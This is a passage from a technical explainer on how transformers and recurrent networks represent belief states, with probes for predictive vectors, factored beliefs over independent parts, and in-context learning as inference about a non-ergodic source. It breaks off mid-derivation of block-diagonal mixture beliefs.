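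The observer's belief starts at the centre, where each of the four tokens has probability 0.25. Seeing a 0 moves the belief to (0, 0.27) and raises the probability of another 0 to 0.269. If a 2 comes next, the belief moves to (0.27, −0.26) and the probability of a 0 falls to 0.232, so the 2 has more than cancelled the effect of the first 0.

Riechers and colleagues trained a transformer, a plain recurrent network, an LSTM and a GRU on each process. The LSTM and GRU are recurrent networks with learned gates that control what the state keeps. All 16 networks had four layers of width 64 and received sequences of eight tokens. As a probe, the researchers fitted one affine map (a linear map plus an offset) from the joined activations of all layers to the predictive vector, using every possible context weighted by how often it occurs.

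They compared the fit with that of the same networks before training. They also compared it with the fit when the target was instead the beliefs of a Markov-order-3 model, an approximation that predicts from the last three tokens alone. For Bloch Walk this approximation has 64 states, one for each combination of three tokens. They chose this number to match the width of the networks.

The trained networks fitted the minimal predictive vectors with low error in all four architectures, and much better than they fitted the Markov beliefs. The untrained networks fitted badly. For transformers and LSTMs, Riechers and colleagues also measured the angle between every pair of beliefs, as cosine similarity, and compared the probe's version with the true one:

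| Process | Smallest kind of finite model | R² for minimal beliefs | R² for Markov-order-3 beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | HMM | 0.99–1.00 | 0.50–0.88 |
| Bloch Walk | quantum | 0.99–1.00 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Moon | GHMM | 0.99–1.00 | 0.36 |

On Bloch Walk, the probe's error fell by more than 80% in the first 20 to 40 of 20,000 training epochs, as the networks' prediction loss also fell. The probe fit better on later layers than on earlier ones, and best on all layers together.

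The recurrent networks are important because the theorem about what a good predictor must remember applies to them directly. In a plain recurrent network, the joined activations are the whole memory. The theorem doesn't require different memories to form any particular shape, so the good linear fit is a separate result. Riechers and colleagues credit Keenan Pepper with finding the same fit for HMM data in a hackathon project in June 2024.

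The comparison with Markov models gives limited evidence about quantum representations. Once three tokens have arrived, the Markov belief assigns probability 1 to the state for the last three tokens, so the probe would have to recover those tokens exactly. A network doesn't need to keep such a record if a few numbers predict just as well. The Markov fit is also poor for Mess3, which is classical. The results therefore favour a compact representation over a record of recent tokens, but they don't include a comparison between the quantum representation and a good classical approximation, such as an HMM with ten or twenty states fitted to the same data.

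A finite classical machine could do everything the experiments require. For any process, some finite HMM can reproduce it exactly over eight tokens. An HMM can need infinitely many states only when the sequences have unlimited length and the probabilities must be exact. Riechers and colleagues acknowledge that the networks match the exotic models only up to the precision of computer arithmetic.

In 2024, forum readers objected that a probe that finds the belief in Mess3 may have found only the next-token prediction. The same objection applies to all three processes in the table. In Bloch Walk, b_x and b_z are simple differences between next-token probabilities, and a linear formula also recovers the Moon vector from its next-token probabilities. The objection does not apply to FRDN, which has two tokens and a vector with four entries, so no linear map can recover the vector from the next-token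 distribution. All four architectures fitted FRDN well, but it is a coarse test. FRDN works much like the probability clock, with one token that resets the vector and another that rotates it, so contexts of up to eight tokens produce at most 16 different vectors, while Mess3 produces thousands.

*What Arranges Features in Activation Space?*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, uses the same four architectures and the same three classes of process. Its main addition is to connect the result to the question of why the features that interpretability researchers find in a network are arranged as they are. It proposes that the data determine which features a network needs for prediction, and that the class of the generator determines how the network arranges them geometrically. A method that looks only for separate directions, such as a sparse autoencoder, could list the pieces of a disk or a curve without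 revealing that they belong to a single shape.

### One geometry, many latent descriptions

Two minimal GHMMs, meaning GHMMs with as few dimensions as the process allows, generate the same process exactly when some invertible matrix S turns one into the other:

η' = ηS, T'^(x) = S^(−1) T^(x) S, 1' = S^(−1) 1

In the product that gives a sequence's probability, each S cancels with an S^(−1). This holds for any invertible S, so there are infinitely many equivalent models, and a linear probe that can recover η can recover ηS just as well. The disk of Bloch Walk is a circle in some coordinates and a long ellipse in others. Distances, angles and the cosine similarities in the table therefore depend on the coordinates the researcher picks for the target.

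Mixtures do not depend on the coordinates. If one predictive vector lies halfway between two others, it gives every future a probability halfway between theirs, whatever S is. Riechers and colleagues explain the similarity between architectures by arguing that these relations belong to the process itself, and that a network receives only tokens from the process, not the researcher's choice of generator.

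The latent states of an HMM are a further choice on top of this one. Take Feng and Meng's alarm, with its quiet and noisy regimes. Here is a second two-state HMM for it. From its quiet state, the four possible steps have these probabilities:

| | Stay | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Silence | 0.71 | 0.11 |

The noisy state is the mirror image, with alarm and silence exchanged. Both HMMs give every sequence the same probability. Two alarms in a row, for instance, have a probability of 0.346 in each. But in the second HMM, the quiet state sounds the alarm 18% of the time instead of 10%, and after one alarm the observer gives the noisy state a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.74. Multiplying the second HMM's belief by 0.8 and adding 0.1 gives the first HMM's belief. An affine probe can include this conversion, so it will fit both HMMs equally well on any network's activations.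 The probe can confirm the predictive geometry, but it can't show which latent states are the real ones.

The triangle around the Mess3 fractal is not unique. After any context, each latent state has a probability of at least 0.0048, so a slightly smaller triangle also contains the whole fractal, and its corners define another valid HMM with three states. No finite set of corners defines a valid HMM for the probability clock, Bloch Walk or Moon. Monràs and Winter describe the general problem of finding an HMM for a given minimal GHMM, where one exists, as open. They also note that the coordinates of a GHMM's vector have no meaning of their own.

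Jaeger interprets the entries of η without using latent states. He chooses a set of future events, exactly one of which must happen, and changes basis so that each entry is the probability of one event. For the clock, the events are that the next two tokens are aa, that they are ab, or that the next token is b. The starting vector becomes (0.218, 0.329, 0.452). The operator for token a still has negative entries in this basis, but every predictive vector is now a probability distribution over these events, so its entries can be checked against the tokens.

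## Factored belief states: one small belief for each part of the world

Mess3 and Bloch Walk each need a predictive vector with only three entries, but most text depends on several things at once. A reader of a crime novel may track where the detective is, who has the letter and whether the butler is lying. Suppose a process has N such parts, each with three states. A joint belief state gives a probability to every combination of states. There are 3^N combinations, and their probabilities sum to 1, so the belief can vary in 3^N − 1 dimensions. A factored belief state keeps a separate belief for each part, and each belief varies in two dimensions, for a total of 2N.

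| Three-state parts | Dimensions of the joint belief | Dimensions of the factored belief |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 242 | 10 |
| 8 | 6,560 | 16 |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion | 40 |

The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, which is too few to linearly store a joint belief about even eight such parts. Factoring would solve this only for some processes.

### What separate beliefs leave out

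Suppose a world has two independent parts with two states each, and an observer's belief is (0.7, 0.3) about the first part and (0.6, 0.4) about the second. Multiplying these gives the joint belief (0.42, 0.28, 0.18, 0.12) over the combinations (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2). Adding the first two entries recovers 0.7, and adding the first and third recovers 0.6. The two small beliefs therefore contain the same information as the joint one.

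The joint beliefs (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) have the same factored form because both give each part even odds. But with the first belief, the observer knows that the two parts are in the same state, so learning the state of one would reveal the other. The factored form loses this one bit of information.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference geometrically. Joint beliefs about four combinations fill a tetrahedron, and those that are products of two smaller beliefs form a curved surface inside it. The surface must be curved because (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) are both products, but the point halfway between them, (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5), is not. Each separate belief is found by adding entries of the joint belief, so the map from joint to separate beliefs is linear. It flattens the tetrahedron onto a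 square. Each point on the curved surface lands on a different point of the square, so a product belief can be recovered from its two parts. A joint belief off the surface can't be, because infinitely many others land on the same point. The same holds for any number of parts, with each part's belief in its own subspace, perpendicular to all the others.

### The condition for losing nothing

A factored belief is therefore lossless if the joint belief stays on the surface as tokens arrive. Shai and colleagues show that it does if the operator for every token is a tensor product of smaller operators, one for each part:

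T^(x) = ⊗_n T_n^(x)

For two parts, this means that the probability of emitting x while the first part moves from i to j and the second from k to l is T_1^(x)_ij times T_2^(x)_kl. Tensor products have the property that

(η_1 ⊗ η_2)(T_1^(x) ⊗ T_2^(x)) = (η_1 T_1^(x)) ⊗ (η_2 T_2^(x))

so a product belief is still a product after the update. Each part can then follow the usual rule without reference to the others:

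η_n' = η_n T_n^(x) / (η_n T_n^(x) 1_n)

For example, two copies of Jurgens and Crutchfield's two-state process can run side by side. Each copy emits a hidden "sub-token", a or b, and each pair of sub-tokens has its own token: A for (b, b), B for (b, a), C for (a, b) and D for (a, a). If the first token is D, the belief about each copy becomes (1/3, 2/3), and the joint belief is (1/9, 2/9, 2/9, 4/9). If B comes next, the first copy has emitted b, so the belief about it becomes (1, 0). The second has emitted another a, so the belief about it becomes (1/4, 3/4). An observer who multiplied the four-state operators would get the product of these two beliefs, (1/4, 3/4, 0, 0).

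The argument also requires the starting belief to be a product belief. If it is slightly correlated instead, repeated updates of this form generally bring it closer to the surface.

The condition fails when a token reveals something about a combination of parts without revealing the state of each part. Suppose each sub-token identifies the state of its part, but the observer sees only whether the two sub-tokens match. If the observer starts with equal probabilities for all four joint states, seeing the token "match" changes the belief to (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5). The operator for "match" is a sum of two tensor products, one for each way of matching, and such a sum is generally not a tensor product. Not knowing which of several sources is producing the text has a similar effect, even if each source factors on its own.

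### Parts that influence one another

The parts don't have to be independent. In a chain of two, the second part's operator can depend on the sub-token z_1 that the first part has just emitted:

T^(x) = T_1^(z_1) ⊗ T_2^(z_2|z_1)

The observer learns z_1 from the token, so it knows which operator to use for the second part. The update therefore still splits in two. Shai and colleagues call such parts conditionally independent.

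*From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a solar-powered Mars rover. The weather determines how much light reaches the rover, and the light charges the battery. An observer who reads both the light meter and the voltmeter can keep separate beliefs about the weather and the battery, because the light reading contains everything about the weather that affects the battery. If the light meter broke, a high voltage would be evidence for both a full battery and clear skies, and the observer could no longer update the two beliefs separately. So an observer can keep separate beliefs about two parts even when one influences the other, as long as the influence passes through something the observer sees.

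However, if the second part's long-run behaviour depends on what the first part emits, the process's stationary distribution is usually not a product of one distribution per part. An observer who starts reading in the middle has missed the earlier outputs, so their beliefs about the two parts are correlated from the start.

Boyd and colleagues prove that the tensor-product form holds for any network of transducers that has no feedback loops. A transducer is like an HMM but also takes an input at each step. If every transducer has the fewest states needed to predict its own output, so does the whole network.

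They also consider the reverse problem of finding the modules in a process that someone has modelled as a single block. One of their tests asks whether a signal X could be driving a signal Y. They define the acausality of that arrangement as

AC = Σ_t I[ Y before t ; X from t onwards | X before t ]

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another once the quantity after the bar is known. If X drives Y and nothing flows back, past values of Y can't reveal anything about the future of X that the past of X doesn't already reveal, and the sum is zero. Past voltages add nothing to a forecast of the light, for instance. Past light readings do help to forecast the voltage, so the voltage can't be what drives the light. Their algorithm looks for the smallest group of signals that the remaining ones could drive, sets it aside as a module, and repeats. A related test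 covers the case where the latent states are known. In a longer version of the rover example with a heater and a thermometer, navigation and weather separate cleanly. Power and temperature stay together as one module, since each affects the other.

The algorithm would be hard to run on real data because it needs the joint statistics of long histories. Boyd and colleagues report no experiments. The algorithm also starts from signals that are already separate, such as a camera image and a voltage, whereas a language model receives a single stream of tokens, with nothing to mark which part of the world a token is about.

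### Five hidden parts behind 432 tokens

Shai and colleagues tested whether a transformer can find the parts from such a stream. They ran three copies of Mess3 and two of Bloch Walk in parallel. A Mess3 process has three possible sub-tokens and a Bloch Walk has four, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations. Each combination became one token with an arbitrary number, and the transformer received only these numbers. Token 347, for example, stands for the sub-tokens 2, 1, 2, 0 and 3.

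Each of the five parts has a predictive vector that varies in two dimensions, so the joint belief varies in 242 dimensions and the factored one in 10. The main network had four layers, a 120-dimensional residual stream and a context of eight tokens. A linear probe on its activations accurately recovered the belief geometry of all five parts. This result is consistent with both forms, because the map from joint to separate beliefs is linear and a probe could recover the five small beliefs just as well from a network that stored the joint one.

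The number of dimensions does distinguish them. Shai and colleagues applied PCA to the activations after the last block and counted the directions needed to explain 95% of the variance. A joint representation would need about 135, since some of its 242 dimensions vary very little. The untrained network needed about 100. The number fell below 10 early in training, then rose and levelled off at 11.

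They next checked whether each part has its own subspace. In the "vary-one" test, they held the sub-tokens of four parts fixed and varied those of the fifth. They subtracted the average activation for each fixed setting, which left the variation due to the fifth part, then pooled the results over many settings and applied PCA. The dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance added up to 14 across the five parts, while the pooled data for all five needed 12, so the parts share few directions.

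Adding up dimensions can't show that the subspaces are perpendicular, though, because two lines that cross at a narrow angle also span two dimensions. So Shai and colleagues measured the overlap between each pair of subspaces as the average squared cosine of the angles between them. The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. During training, the overlap of the two leading directions fell markedly for all ten pairs, and these directions became nearly perpendicular. Random planes also overlap little in a large space, by only about 0.02 on average in 120 dimensions. But the trained activations occupy only about a dozen dimensions, where random planes would overlap by about 0.17.

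The factoring is already visible in the embedding matrix, before any attention or MLP. After training, the matrix has about 12 important directions, the number needed to give each part's sub-tokens their own subspace, with two dimensions for three sub-tokens and three for four (2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3). The network has learned that each of its 432 arbitrary token labels is a combination of five sub-tokens. The embedding encodes only the current token, so it doesn't hold beliefs yet, but later layers can use each sub-token to update the matching belief. The evidence that they do is indirect, because it comes from the geometry and not from changing the activations.

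In another experiment, the five parts formed a chain in which each part's sub-token selected the next part's parameters. The probe again recovered all five geometries, and 10 dimensions were enough to explain 95% of the variance.

### Noise that ties the parts together

In these experiments, a factored belief predicts as well as a joint one. To see what happens when it predicts worse, Shai and colleagues reused the five independent parts and, with probability ε, replaced each token with a different one chosen at random.

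Noise correlates the beliefs because the observer can't tell which tokens are real. Suppose, in a smaller case, that two parts each have two equally likely states, each sub-token reveals its part's state, and ε is 0.2. After the token for (1,1), the joint belief gives (1,1) a probability of 0.8 and each of the other three combinations 0.067, so each part is in state 1 with probability 0.87. If the observer then learned that the first part was in state 2, the token must have been noise, and the probability that the second part is in state 1 would drop to 0.5. Two separate beliefs can't represent this, because multiplying them gives (2,2) a probability of only 0.02 instead of 0.067.

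They trained networks at eight noise levels, from 0 to 50%. At every level, the activations first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. The networks then slowly added dimensions as their loss continued to fall. With up to 5% noise, the final result differed only slightly from the noiseless one. From 10% upwards, the networks used more dimensions as the noise increased, but even at 50% the spread of variance looked more like the factored prediction than the joint one.

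From this, Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring, a tendency that comes from the network and its training rather than from the data. They call this the Factored World Hypothesis, and they call the factored solution a "representational attractor". They expect the hypothesis to hold for large models too, because a joint belief about anything complicated wouldn't fit in the model.

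The results were less clear for recurrent networks, though all of them contained linear representations of the five beliefs. In a plain recurrent network with 32 dimensions, 10 directions explained about 95% of the variance, as in the transformer, but a network with 64 dimensions needed about 16. LSTMs needed more than 10 even with 32 dimensions. A plain network with 256 dimensions had room for the full joint belief, but its representation was still closer to the factored form. It isn't known whether these differences come from the architectures themselves or from how they train.

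### How strong is the evidence for a bias?

Shai and colleagues also trained a transformer with 480 dimensions, and it factored in the same way as the one with 120. This suggests that lack of space doesn't explain the main result, even though a 120-dimensional stream can't hold a joint belief that needs 135 dimensions for 95% of its variance.

They also found no meaningful change with contexts of 33 and 101 tokens. This control is weaker than it seems because, with the parameters of the Mess3 parts (x = 0.15, α = 0.6), a token's influence is below 1% after eight steps. Longer contexts therefore add little information about these parts.

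A more serious problem is that the output stage favours factoring whatever the network does internally. The probability of a token here is the product of five sub-token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

log P(x) = Σ_n log P(z_n)

The unembedding is linear and has to produce these logarithms, which the last layer can supply most directly as five separate contributions. The count of 11 dimensions comes from the output of the last block, so a network could keep a joint belief in its middle layers and still produce this result. The structure in the embedding makes such a joint belief less likely but doesn't rule it out.

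The 2024 objection about Mess3 also applies here. Shai and colleagues state that each part's predictive vector corresponds one-to-one with the distribution over its next sub-token, so the networks may be factoring only their next-token predictions. Parts that work like RRXOR would be a better test.

The early collapse in the noise experiment also has a simpler explanation. Each part's own belief accounts for most of what can be predicted in that data, and the correlations add a little more. Any training method that finds the largest improvements first would pass through a factored stage, even without a bias towards factoring. A better test would use data in which the separate beliefs barely help prediction, such as tokens that encode only whether two sub-tokens match. If networks still factored first, that would be evidence of a bias.

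Counting only the dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance can also miss useful information in directions that vary little, so the factored stage may lose less information than it appears to.

### Networks that work but aren't organised

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue almost the opposite, that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network stores the same regularity several times in unrelated ways, and entangled if things that should be separate interfere with each other.

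Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from a picture of a skull made on Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing their favourites from 15 variants, generation after generation. A small neural network draws each image by taking a pixel's position as input and giving its colour as output. The researchers took the skull's network, kept its architecture, reset its weights to random values and trained them by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, to reproduce the image. The retrained network's image looks the same as the original.

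The two networks are very different inside. We can draw each neuron's activity as an image, because the network has one input for each pixel. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons' images look disorderly, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network can open the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas in the trained network it distorts the picture.

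Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network has the same features as the evolved one, but in a rotated set of directions. They used PCA and also changed many weights at once along random directions. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, and the trained one still lost its structure.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same flaw, but the behavioural evidence is thin. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but failed every time with three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 gets both right. They reply that a newer model may handle more cases while its internal representations remain just as fragmented. That is possible, but it means correct answers can't count against the hypothesis even though errors count for it. Studies of models' internals are more informative. They cite work which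 found that Othello-GPT updates its representation of the board with many narrow rules, such as one for a disc on A4 when B4 and C4 are occupied, rather than one rule for all positions.

Other work on language models is more encouraging. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks governed by a hidden number and found low-dimensional subspaces whose geometry matches that number. But finding one concept in a low-dimensional subspace doesn't show that a model represents many concepts in separate subspaces.

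Shai and colleagues cite the skull paper and write that their own results give reason for optimism. Differences between the experiments could explain the contrast. The skull network has to fit a single image, and noticing the symmetry would not make it more accurate. Shai and colleagues' transformer has to predict sequences it has never seen, and 432 tokens allow far too many sequences to memorise, so finding the parts helps. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that more data might turn a patchwork into a unified representation, and that transformers may behave differently from the simple networks they tested. They expect the problem to be worst where data are scarce. However, *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates their hypothesis to cover data that do factor cleanly. It adds that two representations can agree on everything in the data and still respond differently when someone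 intervenes on them.

The two papers also measure different things. Perpendicular subspaces show that the beliefs are not entangled, at least in the activations, but they don't show whether the network is fractured. The three Mess3 parts in the main experiment have identical parameters, so a unified network would learn one update rule and use it three times. A fractured network would learn three separate rules, each perhaps fractured itself, and could still place the beliefs in three perpendicular planes.

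## Non-ergodic belief states: inferring which source is producing the text

The parts of a factored process all run at once. A training corpus also has parts that are alternatives to each other, because each document comes from one of many sources, such as a recipe site, a law court or a novelist. A reader has to infer the source while following the text. Operators for such a corpus are generally not tensor products, so the argument for separate beliefs doesn't cover it. In *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026) derive the belief an ideal observer would hold in this case and look for it in a trained transformer.

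### Sources that a sequence never leaves

A process is ergodic if one long enough sequence from it shows all of its statistics. Mess3 is ergodic. It visits all three states whichever one it starts in, and the share of A's settles at one third. In a non-ergodic process, each sequence comes entirely from one of several sources, or components, so it shows only that component's statistics no matter how long it runs.

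A corpus of many authors and formats is non-ergodic because a document usually keeps the same language, genre and author throughout. You can't learn how common English is in the corpus from one Portuguese court ruling, however long it is. Ray and colleagues give the example of a text that opens with "Do not make", which could come from a Reddit user or an instruction manual. The next few words will usually show which.

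The definition is an idealisation. In a forum thread, for example, the author changes with every reply, so it is better to treat the author as a latent state inside the thread. An observer who expects such switches can never become certain who will write the next word, just as the belief about Feng and Meng's alarm can never pass 0.8.

### Two coins

Suppose one coin lands heads with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.4. Somebody secretly picks one of them at random and flips only that coin. The component weight w_c is the probability, given the flips so far, that coin c is the one in use, so w_1 and w_2 both start at 0.5. The first coin produces heads, heads, tails with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and the second with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096. The equal priors cancel, which leaves

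w_1 = 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.096) ≈ 0.57

To predict the next flip, the observer averages the two coins' probabilities using these weights:

| Flips so far | Weight on the first coin | P(next flip is heads) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| H | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| HH | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| HHT | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Each head doubles the odds in favour of the first coin, and each tail divides them by three. If the first coin is in use, 20 flips typically include about 16 heads, which puts the odds at 2^16 / 3^4, or about 809 to 1. The wrong coin's weight therefore shrinks roughly exponentially, although an unlucky run can mislead the observer for a while.

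The two coins also form an HMM with two latent states and no moves between them:

T^(heads) = [0.8 0; 0 0.4]

T^(tails) = [0.2 0; 0 0.6]

Their sum is the identity matrix, so every belief satisfies π = πT. The stationary distribution therefore doesn't determine the observer's starting belief. For a network, the prior weights instead come from how often each source appears in training.

### In-context learning as inference about the source

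Large language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. For example, if GPT-3 reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", its most probable next word is "Polish". Researchers call this in-context learning. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the model is inferring which kind of document it is reading. Biographies on Wikipedia tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. The examples make that kind of document more probable, and the model continues accordingly:

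P(output | prompt) = Σ_c w_c P(output | prompt, component c)

Xie and colleagues call the components "concepts", and each one is an HMM with its own transition probabilities.

Prompts differ from ordinary documents, however. Biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so every break between examples is improbable under the right component and may favour a wrong one. For each wrong component, the paper's main theorem compares the information within an example that distinguishes that component from the right one with a bound on the error that the breaks can introduce. The information is measured as a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences (the average log-ratio of the two components' probabilities) over the example's tokens. If it exceeds the bound for every wrong component, the weights on the wrong components shrink towards zero as the number of examples grows, and the model's top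 prediction becomes the best possible one. Longer examples help because they provide more distinguishing information for each break.

To test this, they generated about 10 million tokens from a mixture of five HMMs and trained transformers and LSTMs on this data. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt and with their length. When the training data came from only one of the HMMs, there was no source to infer, so more examples didn't raise accuracy. In-context learning also failed on prompts from HMMs that weren't in the training data.

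Two other results fit the theory less well. Transformers with 12 and 16 layers reached the same loss on held-out text, but their in-context accuracies were 81% and 85%. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that size helps in ways the loss doesn't show, though the margins of error (7 and 3 points) overlap. Accuracy also varied by 10 to 40 points depending on the order of the same four examples. An observer who knew the examples were independent would ignore their order, but order would matter to one who read the prompt as a single continuous document, because each order creates different breaks between examples.

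*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies the same formula to large language models, again with latent concepts as the components.

### The loss at each position

Riechers and colleagues, in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that this ability needs no special explanation. They define in-context learning as the fall in a model's loss from earlier to later positions in the context. At position ℓ, the lowest possible expected loss is

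h_ℓ = average of −log P(token ℓ | first ℓ − 1 tokens)

where P is the true probability. The lowest total loss for a sequence is the sum of these terms, so a network that reaches it must also reach the lowest loss at every position. If the process is stationary, meaning that its statistics don't depend on the position, h_ℓ can never rise with ℓ. The Zero-One-Random process is an example. Over the course of training, the transformers' losses approached the calculated curves for every process that Riechers and colleagues tried.

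This definition is broad enough to include working out the current state of a single ergodic source, which few people would call learning a task. The loss declines much more slowly when the data are non-ergodic. Riechers and colleagues acknowledge that the argument covers only sequences from the training distribution.

They showed this with a bag of N coins whose biases are evenly spaced between 0 and 1. With only a few coins, the excess loss (the amount above its long-run value) eventually falls exponentially. With many coins, some are nearly identical. Telling a coin with bias 0.50 from one with bias 0.51 at odds of 20 to 1 takes about 15,000 flips on average. As N grows without limit, the curve becomes a power law:

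h_ℓ − h ≈ 1/(2ℓ) nats

Here h is the long-run value, and a nat, the unit of information for natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits. The excess is about 0.05 nats after 10 flips and 0.005 after 100, so doubling the context halves it.

Language models' losses also fall roughly as a power law in context length. That doesn't prove the models are inferring a source, because nested grammatical structure can produce a power law even in an ergodic process.

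The loss on one source also depends on what else was in the training data. A network trained only on fair coins would have a loss of 0.693 nats at every position. For an ideal observer who starts out considering every bias equally likely, the expected loss on a fair coin starts at 0.693, rises to about 0.765 after two flips, and then falls back. The first few flips usually look lopsided, so the observer suspects a biased coin. Riechers and colleagues found the same rise and fall in transformers trained on many coins.

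### Induction heads

How much text an observer needs to tell two sources apart depends on how they differ. If one source uses a token that the other never does, a single occurrence of that token identifies the source. If they share a vocabulary but differ in which sequences are possible, the observer needs to see a sequence that only one of them can produce. If they differ only in their probabilities, as the coins do, the observer gradually becomes more confident but never quite certain.

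Riechers and colleagues illustrate the sudden case with two sources that produce filler words and occasionally "Mr." followed by a name. The name is always "Dursley" in one source and always "Wonka" in the other. An ideal observer's loss is one bit on the first name and zero on every later one. A trained two-layer transformer behaved this way, making uncertain predictions for the first name and confident predictions for the rest.

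Transformers can do this with an induction head, a circuit in which attention finds earlier occurrences of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed them. If "Mr. Dursley" has already appeared, the circuit predicts "Dursley" after the next "Mr.". Riechers and colleagues argue that such circuits are useful because the training data are non-ergodic. In another book, the name would have been different. A recurrent network, which can't contain an induction head, reached almost the same loss as a transformer at every position, so the circuit isn't the only way to tell the sources apart.

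An induction head doesn't need to represent any component weights, because it can copy the earlier name. Copying would also work for "Mr. Bucket", a name from neither source, which an observer who believed in only two sources couldn't explain.

### Known sources and new ones

A network trained on many sources can predict in two ways, which Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues call memorising and generalising in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). A memorising predictor stores every training source and infers which one is active. A generalising predictor assumes only that the source came from the same broad distribution as the training sources, and estimates the source's statistics from the context.

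For sources that draw each token independently, as coins do, both have simple formulas. With p_c(a) for the probability of token a under source c, n_a for the number of times a has appeared, t for the number of tokens so far and K for the size of the vocabulary, they are

memorising: P(next token is a) = Σ_c w_c p_c(a)

generalising: P(next token is a) = (n_a + 1)/(t + K)

The generalising formula is exact if every possible source was equally likely beforehand. After heads, heads, tails, the memorising predictor for the two coins gives heads a probability of 0.63 and the generalising one gives 0.60. After ten heads in a row, the memorising predictor gives 0.80 and the generalising one gives 0.92. If the coin is one of the two, 0.80 is right. If it is a new coin with heads on both sides, the memorising predictor will never go above 0.80.

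Transformers often generalise early in training and later lose the ability. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Their model has three adjustable parameters, and it predicted the networks' outputs throughout training almost perfectly. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive the timing from the data alone. They consider D sources, or "topics", and N training documents of T tokens each. A learner that can identify each document's topic has about NT/D tokens from which to estimate it. The excess loss from estimating K probabilities from m tokens is about (K − 1)/(2m), so

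excess loss of the memorising predictor ≈ D(K − 1)/(2NT)

With 512 topics, a vocabulary of 32 tokens and documents of length 128, a corpus of 1,000 documents gives 250 tokens per topic and an excess of about 0.06 nats. Memorising therefore helps only once the training tokens far outnumber the D × K probabilities to be learned. The generalising predictor is much simpler, because it is a linear function of the token counts apart from a final division. A network can learn it from every document, whatever the topic. The amount of data this takes doesn't depend on D, so with enough topics the network learns the generalising predictor first.

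One-layer transformers followed this pattern. With 512 topics, the loss on known and new topics fell together at first. As the amount of training data grew, the loss on known topics kept falling while the loss on new ones rose.

Memorising does have an advantage in speed. Cagnetta and Christensen show that the context needed to identify a known topic grows only as the logarithm of the number of topics, D, so going from a thousand topics to a million roughly doubles it. Beyond that amount of context, the remaining error shrinks exponentially, whereas the error from estimating a new topic, (K − 1)/(2t), shrinks far more slowly.

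Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked for the circuits behind the two strategies. Their sources were Markov chains, in which the next token depends only on the current one, with ten possible tokens. They trained two-layer transformers with a 64-dimensional residual stream. After an early stage in which the networks only counted tokens, the outcome depended on the number of chains:

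| Chains in the training data | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| fewer than about 94 | memorises |
| about 94 to 7,000 | generalises, then memorises |
| more than about 7,000 | keeps generalising |

The lower threshold depends on how fast the network learns each of two competing circuits, an induction head that generalises and a "task recognition head" that memorises. The threshold roughly doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction head, and rose about tenfold when they gave the network the chain's identity. The upper threshold seems to be a limit on how many chains the network can store. Its value is extrapolated from how long the switch to memorising took with fewer chains.

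The task recognition head is the most relevant to belief states. Its second attention layer averages information about pairs of neighbouring tokens over the whole context into a single vector, and the following MLP uses that vector and the current token to make a prediction. Results from linear decoders suggest that the vector encodes the component weights, not the chain's transition probabilities. Gibson and colleagues took the vector from a sequence produced by one chain and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from another. The network's predictions then followed the first chain, which is causal evidence that the network uses its estimate of the source.

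The two strategies also explain why the networks of Xie and colleagues failed on unseen HMMs. Five sources are few enough to memorise, so the networks could do well in training without learning anything more general. Nobody can count the sources in a web corpus, and many of them overlap, so we can't use these thresholds to tell which strategy a large language model uses.

A network also doesn't have to compute exact weights. D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, studied sequences with hidden mixture weights for which the exact answer has no closed formula. Their trained transformers approximated the answer with something close to a single step of an optimisation algorithm.

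### The belief as a list of scaled blocks

Coins and Markov chains have no hidden state beyond the identity of the source. If the components are HMMs, the observer must also track the state within each one. Ray and colleagues combine the components into one large HMM whose latent states are those of all the components together. Its operators are block-diagonal:

T^(x) = [T_1^(x) 0; 0 T_2^(x)]

for two components, and likewise for more. The zeros mean that the process can never move from a state of one component to a state of another. The belief is a list of blocks,

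η = (w_1 η_1, w_2 η_2, …)

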